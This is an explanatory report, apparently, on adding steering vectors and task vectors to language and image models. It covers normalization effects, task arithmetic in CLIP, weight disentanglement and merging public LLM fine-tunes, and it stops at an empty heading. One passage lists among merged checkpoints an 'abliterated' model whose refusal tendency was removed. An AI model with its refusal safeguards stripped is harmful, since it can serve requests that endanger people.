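# Adding steering vectors and task vectors together: what happens in practice

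## What it means to add steering vectors or task vectors

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training, and on its activations, the numbers it computes using those weights as it processes a text. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it further or rewriting its prompt. Two other methods work by adding vectors. A steering vector is a direction in the activations, which a developer adds to them while the model runs to push its output toward a behaviour such as caution or flattery. A task vector is the difference between two sets of weights, which a developer adds to the model's weights before it runs.

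A single steering vector or task vector can change one behaviour. In additive composition, the developer adds several vectors in a weighted sum, with no further training, and expects all the changes at once. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on what the network does between the addition and the output. It also depends on what "compose" means, since the word can refer to at least three different claims.

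### The residual stream and steering vectors

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer assigns each token in the text a vector, which in Llama 2 7B Chat, a model that Meta released in 2023, is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an output from a normalized copy of it and adds that output to the running total, and this running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, slightly simplified, one layer turns the stream h into h″ in two steps:

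h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(Norm(h′))

After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Since the stream is a sum, a vector added at layer 13 stays in the total up to the last layer, alongside whatever the later layers compute in response.

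The commonest way to make a steering vector is the difference in means. It needs texts that show a behaviour and matching texts that do not. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis from Tübingen, gives an example for the preference for immediate rewards. The prompt offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. One copy of it ends with the letter for the 10 dollars, the other with the letter for the 100. Braun ran both copies through Llama 2 7B Chat, recorded the residual stream at the answer letter in layer 13, and repeated this for 250 prompts. The steering vector is

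v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it).

Averaging over many pairs tends to cancel out whatever is peculiar to one question. This method is called Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA). An earlier method, Activation Addition, used a single pair of prompts, according to the survey of methods in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). To steer, the developer replaces h with h + αv at the chosen layer as the model generates text. The coefficient α sets the strength of the push, and a negative coefficient pushes away from the behaviour.

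The same coefficient can make a relatively larger or smaller change in different models or layers, because both the steering vector and the residual stream vary in length. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the stream at that layer. For example, an added vector of length 4 is 4% of the stream's length where the stream has length 100, and 40% where it has length 10.

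### Task vectors

A task vector comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower dataset. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined it as the fine-tuned weights minus the weights of the base model, number by number:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base).

The edited model has weights θ(base) + λτ, where the coefficient λ serves the same purpose as α in steering. Setting λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. To combine several tasks, one adds their task vectors before scaling by λ, which Ilharco and colleagues chose by trying values on held-out data. Negative values are also useful. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model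 predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A LoRA adapter is an alternative that takes fewer resources to train. Training keeps the base weights fixed and learns a low-rank change to selected weight matrices, expressed as the product of two much thinner matrices. Adding that product to the base weights gives the adapted model, so an adapter is in effect a restricted form of task vector, and people add adapters together in the same way.

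*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) uses "task vector" for an activation vector that a model computes from examples in its prompt. In the rest of this report, a task vector is always a difference between weights.

### Three claims behind the word "compose"

The weakest claim is the geometric one that the vectors are nearly orthogonal, or close to right angles to each other. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

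Two vectors are functionally additive if adding both changes the model's outputs by the sum of the changes each causes alone, relative to the untouched model. Any departure from this is interference, including cases where one vector strengthens the other. For pairs of task vectors, the departure can be expressed as an interaction ratio. A claim of additivity needs to state the scale used to measure outputs, because effects that add up in logits generally don't add up in probabilities.

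Users care about the behavioural claim that the generated text will show every intended behaviour and be fluent. Researchers usually check this with a judge model, a second language model that rates each text, often from 0 to 100, on how strongly it shows a trait (the trait expression score) and whether it makes sense (the coherence score).

It is tempting to treat these claims as a chain in which each secures the next. Neither link holds.

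Near-orthogonality between two steering vectors is weak evidence that their effects on the output will add, because two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space almost always have a cosine close to zero. Nearly orthogonal vectors can also have similar effects. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compares two sets of steering vectors for the same author styles in a space of 2,560 dimensions, one extracted by hand-designed contrast and the other predicted by a trained network. The average cosines between the two sets were between −0.03 and −0.05 at the three layers studied, yet both sets reached comparable style accuracy.

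Normalization is one reason for the gap. The common version, RMSNorm, keeps a vector's direction and rescales it to a fixed length. For example, if the stream has length 10 and normalization always restores that length, adding a vector a of length 4 at right angles to the stream increases the total to 10.8, and rescaling reduces a's contribution from 4 to 3.7. Adding a second vector b, also of length 4 and at right angles to both, increases the total before rescaling to 11.5 and leaves only 3.5 of a. The second vector weakens the first even though they share no direction. Normalization can have a large effect in practice. *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a 2025 study of the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, traced the poor results of steering at layer 24 to the normalization at the entrance to layer 25. Inserting the vector just after that step largely restored performance.

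The later layers add their own distortion because their attention and feed-forward parts are nonlinear. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the logits after steering as Norm(h + αv + R(α))W, where h is now the unsteered stream at the steered layer, W is the output matrix, and R(α) collects everything that the later layers add. Their simplified theoretical model drops both the normalization and R. In that model, the effects of summed vectors on the logits would add exactly, so a real transformer can depart from additivity through those two omitted terms. The effects on token probabilities would not add even in the simplified model. They prove for that model, and observe in real ones, that most tokens belonging to the target concept become more likely as α grows, reach a peak and then become less likely again. Adding the same vector twice doubles α, so even the effects of two copies of one vector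 on token probabilities need not add.

Task vectors have a similar problem for a different reason. Suppose two successive layers have weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and, for simplicity, nothing nonlinear between them. Task vector A changes the matrices by A₁ and A₂, and task vector B changes them by B₁ and B₂. With both vectors added, the network computes (W₂ + A₂ + B₂)(W₁ + A₁ + B₁). This product contains the terms A₂B₁ and B₂A₁, which don't appear when either vector is added alone. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) describes a favourable case, called weight disentanglement, in which each task vector changes the model's output only on inputs from its own task.

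Raj tested how well the angle between two steering vectors predicts their effects on each other's behaviours, using four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and hallucination. Raj steered toward one behaviour, measured each of the other six on two-choice questions, and repeated this at seven depths, for a total of 1,176 measurements. The cosine of the angle weakly predicted the direction of the effect on the other behaviour, with a rank correlation of 0.290. It did not predict the size of the effect, since the correlation between absolute values was 0.042, which is indistinguishable from zero.

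Even when outputs add, judged behaviour may not be good, because ratings saturate. Taimeskhanov and colleagues asked a judge model whether a concept was present in steered text and found a mostly S-shaped curve that was flat, then steep, then flat again as the coefficient rose. Suppose a trait score follows the standard S-curve (the logistic function), and each of two vectors moves the model 2 units along the horizontal axis, perfectly additively. If the untouched model scores 50, one vector brings it to 88 and both bring it to 98. The gains are 38 each separately but only 48 together, which looks like interference. If the untouched model scores 2 instead, one of the same vectors brings it to 12 and both bring it to 50, which looks like mutual reinforcement. Additive outputs also don't protect fluency, since two vectors' effects can add perfectly and still make the model produce gibberish.

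### Leakage and total push: a worked example

Let a and b be steering vectors of length 1 with cosine c, each added with coefficient 4. The sum, 4a + 4b, pushes along a by its projection onto a, which is 4 + 4c = 4(1 + c). By symmetry, it pushes equally far along b. The length of the sum is √(16 + 16 + 32c) = 4√(2 + 2c).

| Cosine c | Push along each vector | Length of the sum | Squared length, relative to one vector |
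|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 5.7 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6.9 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 8.0 | 4 |

The 4c term is leakage, a push along a that comes from b. With a cosine of 0.5, the total push along a is 6 instead of the intended 4, and with a cosine of −0.5 it is only 2. Cosines of about this size occur in practice. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) compared vectors for five conversational tones in Llama-3.2-3B and found cosines of 0.46 between casual and empathetic and −0.45 between concise and expert. Its vectors for personality traits also differed in length, and at one layer the longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If the vectors are added without rescaling, the longest one dominates the sum.

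The obvious fix is orthogonalization, which removes from b the part that lies along a, leaving b − ca. The push along a is then exactly 4 whatever the cosine, but at c = −0.5 the push along the original b drops to 1, below the 2 from the plain sum. Orthogonalizing a against b instead would shift this loss to a. Orthogonalization also removes only the geometric overlap, and Raj's correlations suggest that this may have little bearing on behaviour.

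The length of the sum matters separately from its direction. If each vector has unit length and a coefficient of 4, two vectors at right angles sum to a length of 5.7, and four sum to 8. If every pair among the four has a cosine of 0.5, the total is 12.6. A developer who found a coefficient of 4 safe for each vector alone has not tested a total that large. Braun gives the usual hypothesis that a large enough push moves the activations outside the range the later layers were trained on, which makes their output incoherent. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) lists lost fluency, higher perplexity and repetition as symptoms, and rescales the steered stream to its original length to remedy them.

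For small coefficients α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove in their simplified model that the loss in predicting text rises with α², and they observed the same U-shape around zero in real models on a million tokens of web text. If pushes of the same size did equal damage in every direction, the last column of the table would give the damage from adding two vectors, which is twice that of one vector when they are at right angles and three times when their cosine is 0.5. Some directions do more damage than others, so this is only a rule of thumb. It also breaks down for very large pushes, where the loss levels off because the output no longer depends on the prompt. In Raj's data, larger pushes also tended to add more loss on Wikipedia text, with a rank correlation of 0.819 between the relative size of the push and the added loss.

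The same geometry applies to task vectors in the space of weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned from one base usually stay in a common region of low loss. It also shows that the loss of two models' average exceeds the mean of their separate losses by at most a constant times the squared distance between the models. Averaging two fine-tuned models is the same as adding both task vectors to the base with coefficient ½. The bound does not cover the sum with coefficient 1, which in general lies off the line between the two models.

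### What a test of composition has to measure

A result such as "the combined model scored 70 on both traits" means little in isolation. An informative test needs four sets of measurements, all against the untouched model:

- Each vector alone, at the coefficient it will have in the sum. Without these there is no prediction for the sum to match or miss.
- The sum, with a separate score for every target behaviour. An average can hide a trait that vanished, which is why Ghasemi and colleagues use a combined score that is positive only if every target improves.
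- Behaviours that nobody meant to change, since a change in one of them is a side effect that the target scores cannot reveal.
- Fluency and general ability, through perplexity, coherence scores and standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Raj's study of single vectors shows how much the last item depends on the choice of tests. Raj selected coefficients that kept losses on three standard benchmarks within 3 percentage points. At those settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in the selection, still fell by 10.2 points on average, though the samples were small and only 14 of 56 cases showed a clear decrease. The format of the test also matters. Some vectors moved hallucination up or down as intended on two-choice questions, but in free writing, steering in either direction raised the judge's hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to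 4.

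## Adding task vectors in image classifiers, and why it worked

Adding task vectors first worked well in image classification. The main experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and used models with at most a few hundred million weights, so they provide little direct evidence about current language models. But they led to the most developed explanation of why adding task vectors can work. That explanation relies on a feature of image classification that a chat model's traits don't share.

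### Eight tasks in one model

Ilharco and colleagues used CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector with the vectors of short texts such as "a photo of a cat", one for each class, and picks the closest. A new task requires only a new list of class names. Fine-tuning therefore adds no weights, so each weight in the base model can be subtracted from the matching weight in the fine-tuned model.

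The experiments used three image encoders, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/14. All are Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The eight tasks were to recognize car models, textures, scenes, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers and the content of satellite images, which had two datasets. For each task, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder for 2,000 steps and kept the text side fixed.

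They then added the task vectors for every possible subset of the eight tasks, scaling each sum by a coefficient λ that they varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Because some tasks are harder than others, they divided the accuracy on each task by that of a model fine-tuned on that task alone. By this measure, models with two task vectors kept 98.9% of the accuracy on average, and the best model with all eight kept 91.2%. A single model fine-tuned jointly on all eight datasets reached 99.4%, so one network can evidently handle all eight tasks, and most of the shortfall comes from adding the vectors.

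The 91.2% is harder to interpret for two reasons. First, CLIP can already do these tasks to some extent. The untouched ViT-L/14 averaged 64.8%, against 94.0% after fine-tuning on each task, so it starts at about 69% on the normalized scale. Second, scaling coefficients between 0.3 and 0.5 were close to the best in many cases, so each task often got less than half of its own vector. The lost accuracy therefore combines interference from the other seven vectors with the weakening of the task's own vector, and normalized accuracy can't separate the two.

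Ilharco and colleagues tested side effects more cleanly by subtracting one task vector at a time and measuring accuracy on ImageNet, a large general dataset, as a control. They chose the largest coefficient that kept at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. In ViT-L/14, average accuracy on the subtracted task fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector with the same length in every layer caused the same drop on ImageNet but left accuracy on the target task at 60.9%. The forgetting therefore came from the task vector's direction, not from the size of the change to the weights.

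When λ = 0.5, adding the two task vectors amounts to averaging the weights of the two fine-tuned models. Ilharco and colleagues compared this averaged model with an ensemble, which runs both models and combines their outputs. Across pairs of tasks, the two accuracies had a correlation of 0.99, and the ensemble was slightly more accurate. This suggests that averaging weights had roughly the same effect as averaging outputs, although they compared accuracies, not outputs on individual images.

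Ilharco and colleagues also measured the cosines between task vectors and found most of them close to zero. They speculated that this near-orthogonality lets task vectors combine with little interference, but as with steering vectors, small cosines are only weak evidence for this. The largest cosines are more informative because they reflect what the tasks have in common. They were between handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, which all involve reading digits, and between the two satellite datasets.

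### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for the property that makes the sum work, using the same CLIP models and tasks. Let f(x; θ) be the model's output for an input x when its weights are θ. Let θ₀ be the base weights, τₜ the task vector for task t, αₜ its coefficient, and Dₜ the set of inputs that belong to the task. The model is weight-disentangled for n tasks if

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + … + gₙ(x; αₙτₙ),

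where each gₜ is zero for every input outside Dₜ, and g₀ is zero for every input that belongs to any of the tasks.

For an image of a digit, every term on the right is zero except the one for digits, so the model with all eight vectors gives exactly the same output as it would with the digit vector alone. For an image that belongs to none of the tasks, only g₀ is left, and the output is that of the base model. The definition requires that no two of the sets overlap. Under this definition, a disentangled model can still misclassify digits if the digit vector is poor, and each gₜ can be nonlinear in its task vector.

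Real models satisfy this only approximately, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues defined a disentanglement error for pairs of tasks. On each task's images, they compared the class the model predicted with that task's vector alone to the class it predicted with both vectors, at the same coefficients. The error is the sum of the two rates of disagreement. If the second vector changes the prediction on 3% of the digits and the first changes it on 5% of the satellite images, the error is 0.08. Because the task's own coefficient is the same on both sides of the comparison, this error isolates interference, which normalized accuracy does not. In ViT-B/32 the error was small in a region around the base weights and grew when both coefficients went above 1, which fits the finding that the best coefficients are usually below 1.

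Disentanglement comes from pre-training, the long first stage of training on general data. When the same researchers fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 from random weights, it averaged 48.5% accuracy on the single tasks. Adding the eight task vectors together gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025), a doctoral thesis by one of the co-authors, keeps this explanation and describes disentanglement as a form of compositionality among tasks.

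### Fine-tuning a linearized model

An earlier hypothesis held that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network responds to the change linearly. In that case, a first-order approximation should be able to replace the network:

f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) gives the rate at which the outputs for x change as each weight moves away from its base value. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues put ordinary task vectors into the linear approximation based on this gradient and found clearly lower accuracy on single tasks. Adding eight vectors also worked less well in the linear version, which reached 57.1% accuracy with ViT-B/32, compared with 71.4% for the real network. CLIP was therefore not fine-tuning in the linear regime. However, after the addition, the linear version kept 81.9% of its own single-task accuracy, while the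 real network kept 76.5%.

That suggested training the linear version directly, so that it would start from a higher single-task accuracy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the base weights θ₀ and replace the network with f_lin. Its output still depends on the image in a complicated way, but it depends on τ linearly.
2. Fine-tune τ on one task with the usual loss. For each image, the software computes the base output and the product τ · ∇f(x; θ₀) together, without ever storing the full gradient.
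3. Repeat this from the same θ₀ for every other task.
4. Add the resulting vectors, multiply the sum by one coefficient and use it in f_lin. The linear version remains the model in use, and the developer does not put the sum back into the original network.

The table gives average accuracy over the eight tasks, followed by the share of single-task accuracy kept, both in percent.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
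|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, eight vectors added | 71.4 / 76.5 | 75.5 / 80.0 | 85.1 / 88.8 |
| Linearized fine-tuning, eight vectors added | 76.5 / 85.4 | 81.3 / 86.0 | 88.5 / 93.5 |

Subtraction improved too. In ViT-L/14, accuracy on the subtracted task fell to 7.9%, compared with 18.0% for ordinary task vectors, while control accuracy was 72.5% for both.

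Linearization helps because it removes every product of two task vectors, such as the terms A₂B₁ and B₂A₁ in the two-layer example in the previous section. On an image of a digit, the satellite vector then interferes only through its dot product with that image's gradient, which is the same whichever other vectors are added. Training on satellite images makes the satellite vector roughly a weighted sum of gradients for those images. If these gradients are nearly at right angles to those for digits, the dot product is close to zero. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found signs of this separation in CLIP. The components that the linearized model used to learn one dataset were much stronger on images from that dataset than on images from a control dataset.

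Linearity alone isn't enough to make adding task vectors work, as the randomly initialized networks show. In a linearized model, the vectors' contributions to the output add exactly, apart from a final rescaling that never changes the chosen class. Yet linearized fine-tuning of the random ViT-B/32 gave 27.8% accuracy on single tasks and 3.8% after addition, because each vector also greatly changed the model's outputs on the other tasks' images.

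The same simplification lowers single-task accuracy. In f_lin the gradients stay at their base values, so training can only reweight a fixed description of each image, while ordinary fine-tuning can change the description as it proceeds. For CLIP the loss was small in most cases and shrank with model size, and the linearized models still did better after addition because they kept a larger share of their accuracy. A linearized ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet labels also kept a larger share, but it averaged only 41.8% after addition, against 54.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. Linearization also makes the model two to three times slower to run and roughly doubles the memory needed for training.

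Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), treats task vectors as approximate gradients. If fine-tuning consisted of one step of gradient descent with step size η on the loss Lₜ, the task vector would be −η∇Lₜ(θ₀). The sum of the task vectors would then be −η∇(L₁ + … + Lₙ)(θ₀), which is exactly one step of joint training on all the tasks. With more steps the equality fails, because the later gradients for each task are taken at different weights. Some early results fit this account. Ilharco and colleagues found that higher learning rates hurt the sum more than they hurt the separate models, and that task vectors from the first few hundred steps worked about as well as the final ones.

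### Image models without a text encoder

Most pre-trained image models have no text encoder and cannot take a new list of class names. These closed-vocabulary models need a separate output layer, or head, for each new task. Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard (2024), in *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*, tested whether addition works for them too. They first trained a head for each task with the encoder fixed (linear probing), then fine-tuned the encoder with the head fixed. To merge the models, they added the eight encoder vectors and attached the head for whichever task they were testing.

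All the pre-training methods tested produced some disentanglement around the base weights, though learning from images without labels or captions produced less. The high accuracies after addition look less impressive when compared with those from linear probing alone. The table gives average accuracy in percent for ViT-B/16 encoders. The masked autoencoder and DINO learned from unlabelled images, and the last row uses CLIP's image encoder without its text encoder.

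| Pre-training | Fine-tuned on each task | Heads only, encoder untouched | Eight vectors added | Best coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels (ImageNet-21k) | 91.7 | 80.7 | 81.7 | 0.05 |
| Masked autoencoder | 84.5 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 0.05 |
| DINO | 90.6 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 0 |
| CLIP (LAION-2B) | 92.6 | 86.0 | 89.6 | 0.15 |

With DINO, the best coefficient was zero, so its normalized accuracy of 90.9% is the score of a model with no task vectors added. In the other rows, the task vectors improved the score by 0.3 to 3.6 points over the heads alone. A high normalized accuracy is therefore weak evidence that addition worked unless the same table shows the score at coefficient zero.

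The order of training also mattered a lot. When Hazimeh and colleagues trained the head and encoder together, the CLIP encoder in the last row still reached 92.0% on single tasks but only 47.0% after adding all eight vectors. These models still had a large region of low pairwise disentanglement error. Most of them kept high accuracy with two or three tasks, but accuracy declined as more were added, so a test on pairs would have missed the problem.

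### Enforcing disentanglement during training

TIES and other merging methods edit finished task vectors. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, instead changed the fine-tuning to produce task vectors that combine better. They start from an ideal model in which each task uses its own internal features, with no overlap. They prove that such a model is weight-disentangled if the linear approximation holds. They also prove that the columns for different tasks in its weight matrices are orthogonal.

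The evidence for this theory is that the angles between columns in a pre-trained CLIP model cluster sharply around 90 degrees. But the angles between random columns of that length would cluster in much the same way, so this lends the theory little support.

Since real tasks do share features, the method acts on the weight changes. If ΔW is the change that fine-tuning makes to one weight matrix, the training loss gets an extra penalty, summed over layers:

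‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖².

The penalty is zero when the columns of ΔW are at right angles to one another and each has length 1. Computing it requires no data from the other tasks. Liu and colleagues argue that this internal structure also tends to push the vectors of different tasks toward right angles, and they found lower cosine similarities between task vectors in ViT-B/16.

With ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty raised accuracy by 2.3 to 4.2 points after eight vectors were added, depending on the encoder. In ViT-L/14, accuracy rose from 84.1% to 88.2%. Fine-tuning only the attention parts with the penalty gave the best result, 90.4%. The penalty also improved subtraction in most cases, but not in linearized ViT-L/14 models, where accuracy on the subtracted task stayed at 8.4%.

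The normalized accuracies rose much more, to 100.1% for ordinary fine-tuning in ViT-L/14. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that interference had almost disappeared, but the figures also rose partly because the penalty made the single-task models worse. Dividing the average accuracy by the normalized accuracy gives a rough accuracy for the single-task models, which falls from about 94% to about 88% for ViT-L/14 and from about 91% to about 78% for ViT-B/32. The merged models are better in absolute terms, so the method has practical value, but the normalized figures overstate the gain. The theory also has a gap, because its proofs assume the linear approximation that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found to fail for ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP.

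### Separate inputs and shared inputs

In all these experiments, each image belongs to one task. A digit vector has to improve the answers on digits without changing those on cars and satellite images, but it never has to combine with another vector to produce the right answer on the same image. The evaluation makes this easier by supplying the class names or head for the task, so the model doesn't have to choose between digit and car labels. Accuracy also counts only the top class, so interference can shift every score without lowering accuracy as long as the top class stays the same.

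Traits of a chat model, unlike these image classification tasks, can apply to the same inputs. Suppose a developer wants a model to be both concise and warm, and trains one task vector for each. Both should act on every prompt, so D₁ and D₂ are the same set. If the disentanglement condition applied here, the model with both vectors would have to give the same output as the model with only the concise vector and the model with only the warm one. This is possible only if the two vectors have identical effects. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues exclude this case by requiring sets that don't overlap.

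The developer needs functional additivity on a shared input, where both vectors change the output and the changes add up. In a disentangled classifier, at most one vector changes the output for any image. Successful addition in such a classifier shows that a vector can have almost no effect on images it isn't meant to affect. It doesn't show what happens when two vectors both have large effects on the same input.

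Adding task vectors can work in language models too, so language itself is not the difficulty. Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of task vectors from six public versions of T5, a text model from Google, fine-tuned for tasks such as judging film reviews, summarizing news and answering questions. The pairs kept 96.7% of single-task performance on average. But a film review and a news article are separate inputs, just as a digit and a satellite image are. Combining skills in mathematics and translation should likewise work better than combining two styles of answering, because most prompts call for only one of the two skills.

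## Merging public fine-tunes of large language models

Anyone can download several fine-tuned versions of the same open language model and merge them. Song and Zheng report that such merges have reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. These merges are a harder test of addition than the eight image tasks, because nobody designed the fine-tunes to be combined. Two fine-tunes may add the same skill in different ways, or one may undo a behaviour that another strengthens.

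### Twelve checkpoints for each base model

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested merging public fine-tunes of four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. For each base model, they downloaded 12 public checkpoints (saved sets of fine-tuned weights). The 12 for Llama 3.2 3B include models for mathematics, coding and safety, a smart-home assistant, a model that evaluates offers on the television show Shark Tank, and an "abliterated" model, whose maker removed its tendency to refuse requests.

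They drew 15 random subsets at each of five sizes (2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 models) and also merged all 12. They applied six merging methods to the same subsets and tested each merged model on 16 standard benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, science and reasoning.

Hitit and colleagues describe Task Arithmetic, the simplest of the six methods, as a plain sum of task vectors with coefficient 1. However, they left on a default in the merging software that divides this sum by the number of checkpoints. A merge of 12 checkpoints was therefore still a sum of task vectors, but each had a coefficient of 1/12.

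### Methods for removing interference

The other methods try to combine task vectors more carefully. The best known is *TIES-Merging* (2023), which treats small weight changes as noise and opposite signs as conflict. It has three steps:

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest changes and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
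3. Average: for each weight, average only the changes that have the elected sign.

The developer then multiplies the result by a coefficient λ and adds it to the base model. Here is an example with three models and three weights, where trimming keeps the two largest changes in each model.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.9 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Model B | +0.5 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
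| Model C | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| A after trimming | +0.9 | 0 | +0.5 |
| B after trimming | 0 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| C after trimming | −0.6 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Total, which sets the sign | +0.3 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| TIES result | +0.9 | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| Plain average | +0.27 | +0.30 | −0.07 |

Models A and B change weight 3 in opposite directions, so their plain average is close to zero. TIES drops A's change and applies B's in full. The TIES result has a length of 1.30, about three times the plain average's 0.41. This calculation uses the formula in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024). Hitit and colleagues instead divide by the total number of models in the last step, which would reduce the length to 0.52, still more than the plain average's.

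DARE, from *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), sets most of each task vector to zero before merging and scales up the rest to compensate. Subspace methods split each layer's weight change into its main directions. TSV-Merge then makes the directions of different tasks orthogonal, Iso-C gives all directions equal strength, and Subspace Boosting strengthens the weak ones. Hitit and colleagues tested these three subspace methods along with TIES and Model Stock, which moves from the base toward the average of the checkpoints by an amount that depends on the angles between them.

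### Small gains from averaging

The table shows the change in accuracy from the base model, in percentage points, averaged over the four bases. Subspace Boosting appears twice because it modifies the output of another method.

| Method | 2 merged | 6 merged | 12 merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic (average) | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| Task Arithmetic + Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
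| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| TIES + Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.31 | +0.36 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Averaging was the only method that improved noticeably and reliably on the base model. Averaging two checkpoints beat the base about half the time, and averaging six or more beat it in every subset tested. The gains were mostly below 1 point. With all 12 checkpoints, they ranged from 0.74 points for Qwen3 8B to 1.56 for Llama 3.1 8B. Individually, only a quarter of the checkpoints beat their base, and on average they scored 1.11 points below it.

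Hitit and colleagues conclude that the checkpoints hold complementary knowledge that averaging can extract. But they tested single checkpoints only at full strength, while averaging 12 checkpoints scales each task vector to a twelfth. Adding a single task vector at that strength might also improve the model a little. Because they didn't test this, the results don't show how much of the gain comes from combining the checkpoints and how much from weakening them.

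The paper also reports that merges of 12 checkpoints beat the best single checkpoint by 0.82 points for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.72 for Qwen3 4B and 1.49 for Qwen3 8B, but fell 0.58 short for Llama 3.1 8B. These margins are too favourable, because in the same table 17% to 75% of the single checkpoints, depending on the base, score above the "best" one. For Qwen3 4B, the "best" checkpoint scores 54.5%, below the base model's 55.3%, although a quarter of the checkpoints beat that base. The merge leads the base by 0.88 points, so its true margin over the best checkpoint must be smaller than that and could be negative. By the same reasoning, the margin for Qwen3 8B must be below 0.74 points.

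### Why the more careful methods did worse

Much of the difference between methods comes from how far each one moved the weights. Averaging, TIES and Model Stock generally kept the weights within a distance of 50 from the base model, however many checkpoints were merged. TSV-Merge and Iso-C often moved them 100 to 300 in the smaller models and more than 300 in the 8B models, and these larger distances coincided with the largest losses.

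Averaging stays close to the base model because the average task vector is short. The task vectors were nearly orthogonal, and if 12 orthogonal vectors each have length 1, their sum has length 3.5 and their average 0.29. The difference comes from dividing by 12, which is the main reason the average is short. Hitit and colleagues describe the short average as cancellation, but orthogonal vectors don't cancel. When they left out the division, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose. With the division, accuracy was flat for λ between 0.1 and 1.9 and dropped sharply at λ = 10, where each vector's coefficient is 0.83. The plain sum in the formula uses a coefficient of 1, which would have moved the model even further from the base.

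The subspace methods probably didn't apply that division. Iso-C replaces the strengths of all directions with their mean, which can never lengthen a weight change. Its result was several times longer than the average, so it must have started from something longer, most likely the undivided sum. TSV-Merge also keeps the full length of what it combines, and both methods ran at λ = 1. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether their directions are worse, because the weight changes differ in length as well as direction.

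TIES has the opposite problem. Its accuracy fell steadily as λ rose, so Hitit and colleagues used λ = 0.1, the smallest value they tried, which barely changed the model. They suggest accuracy fell because TIES keeps large changes and forces them to agree in sign, even though those changes may not encode any shared skill in a random set of checkpoints. This fits the example above, where the elected change on weight 3 comes only from model B.

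### Whether the separate skills survived

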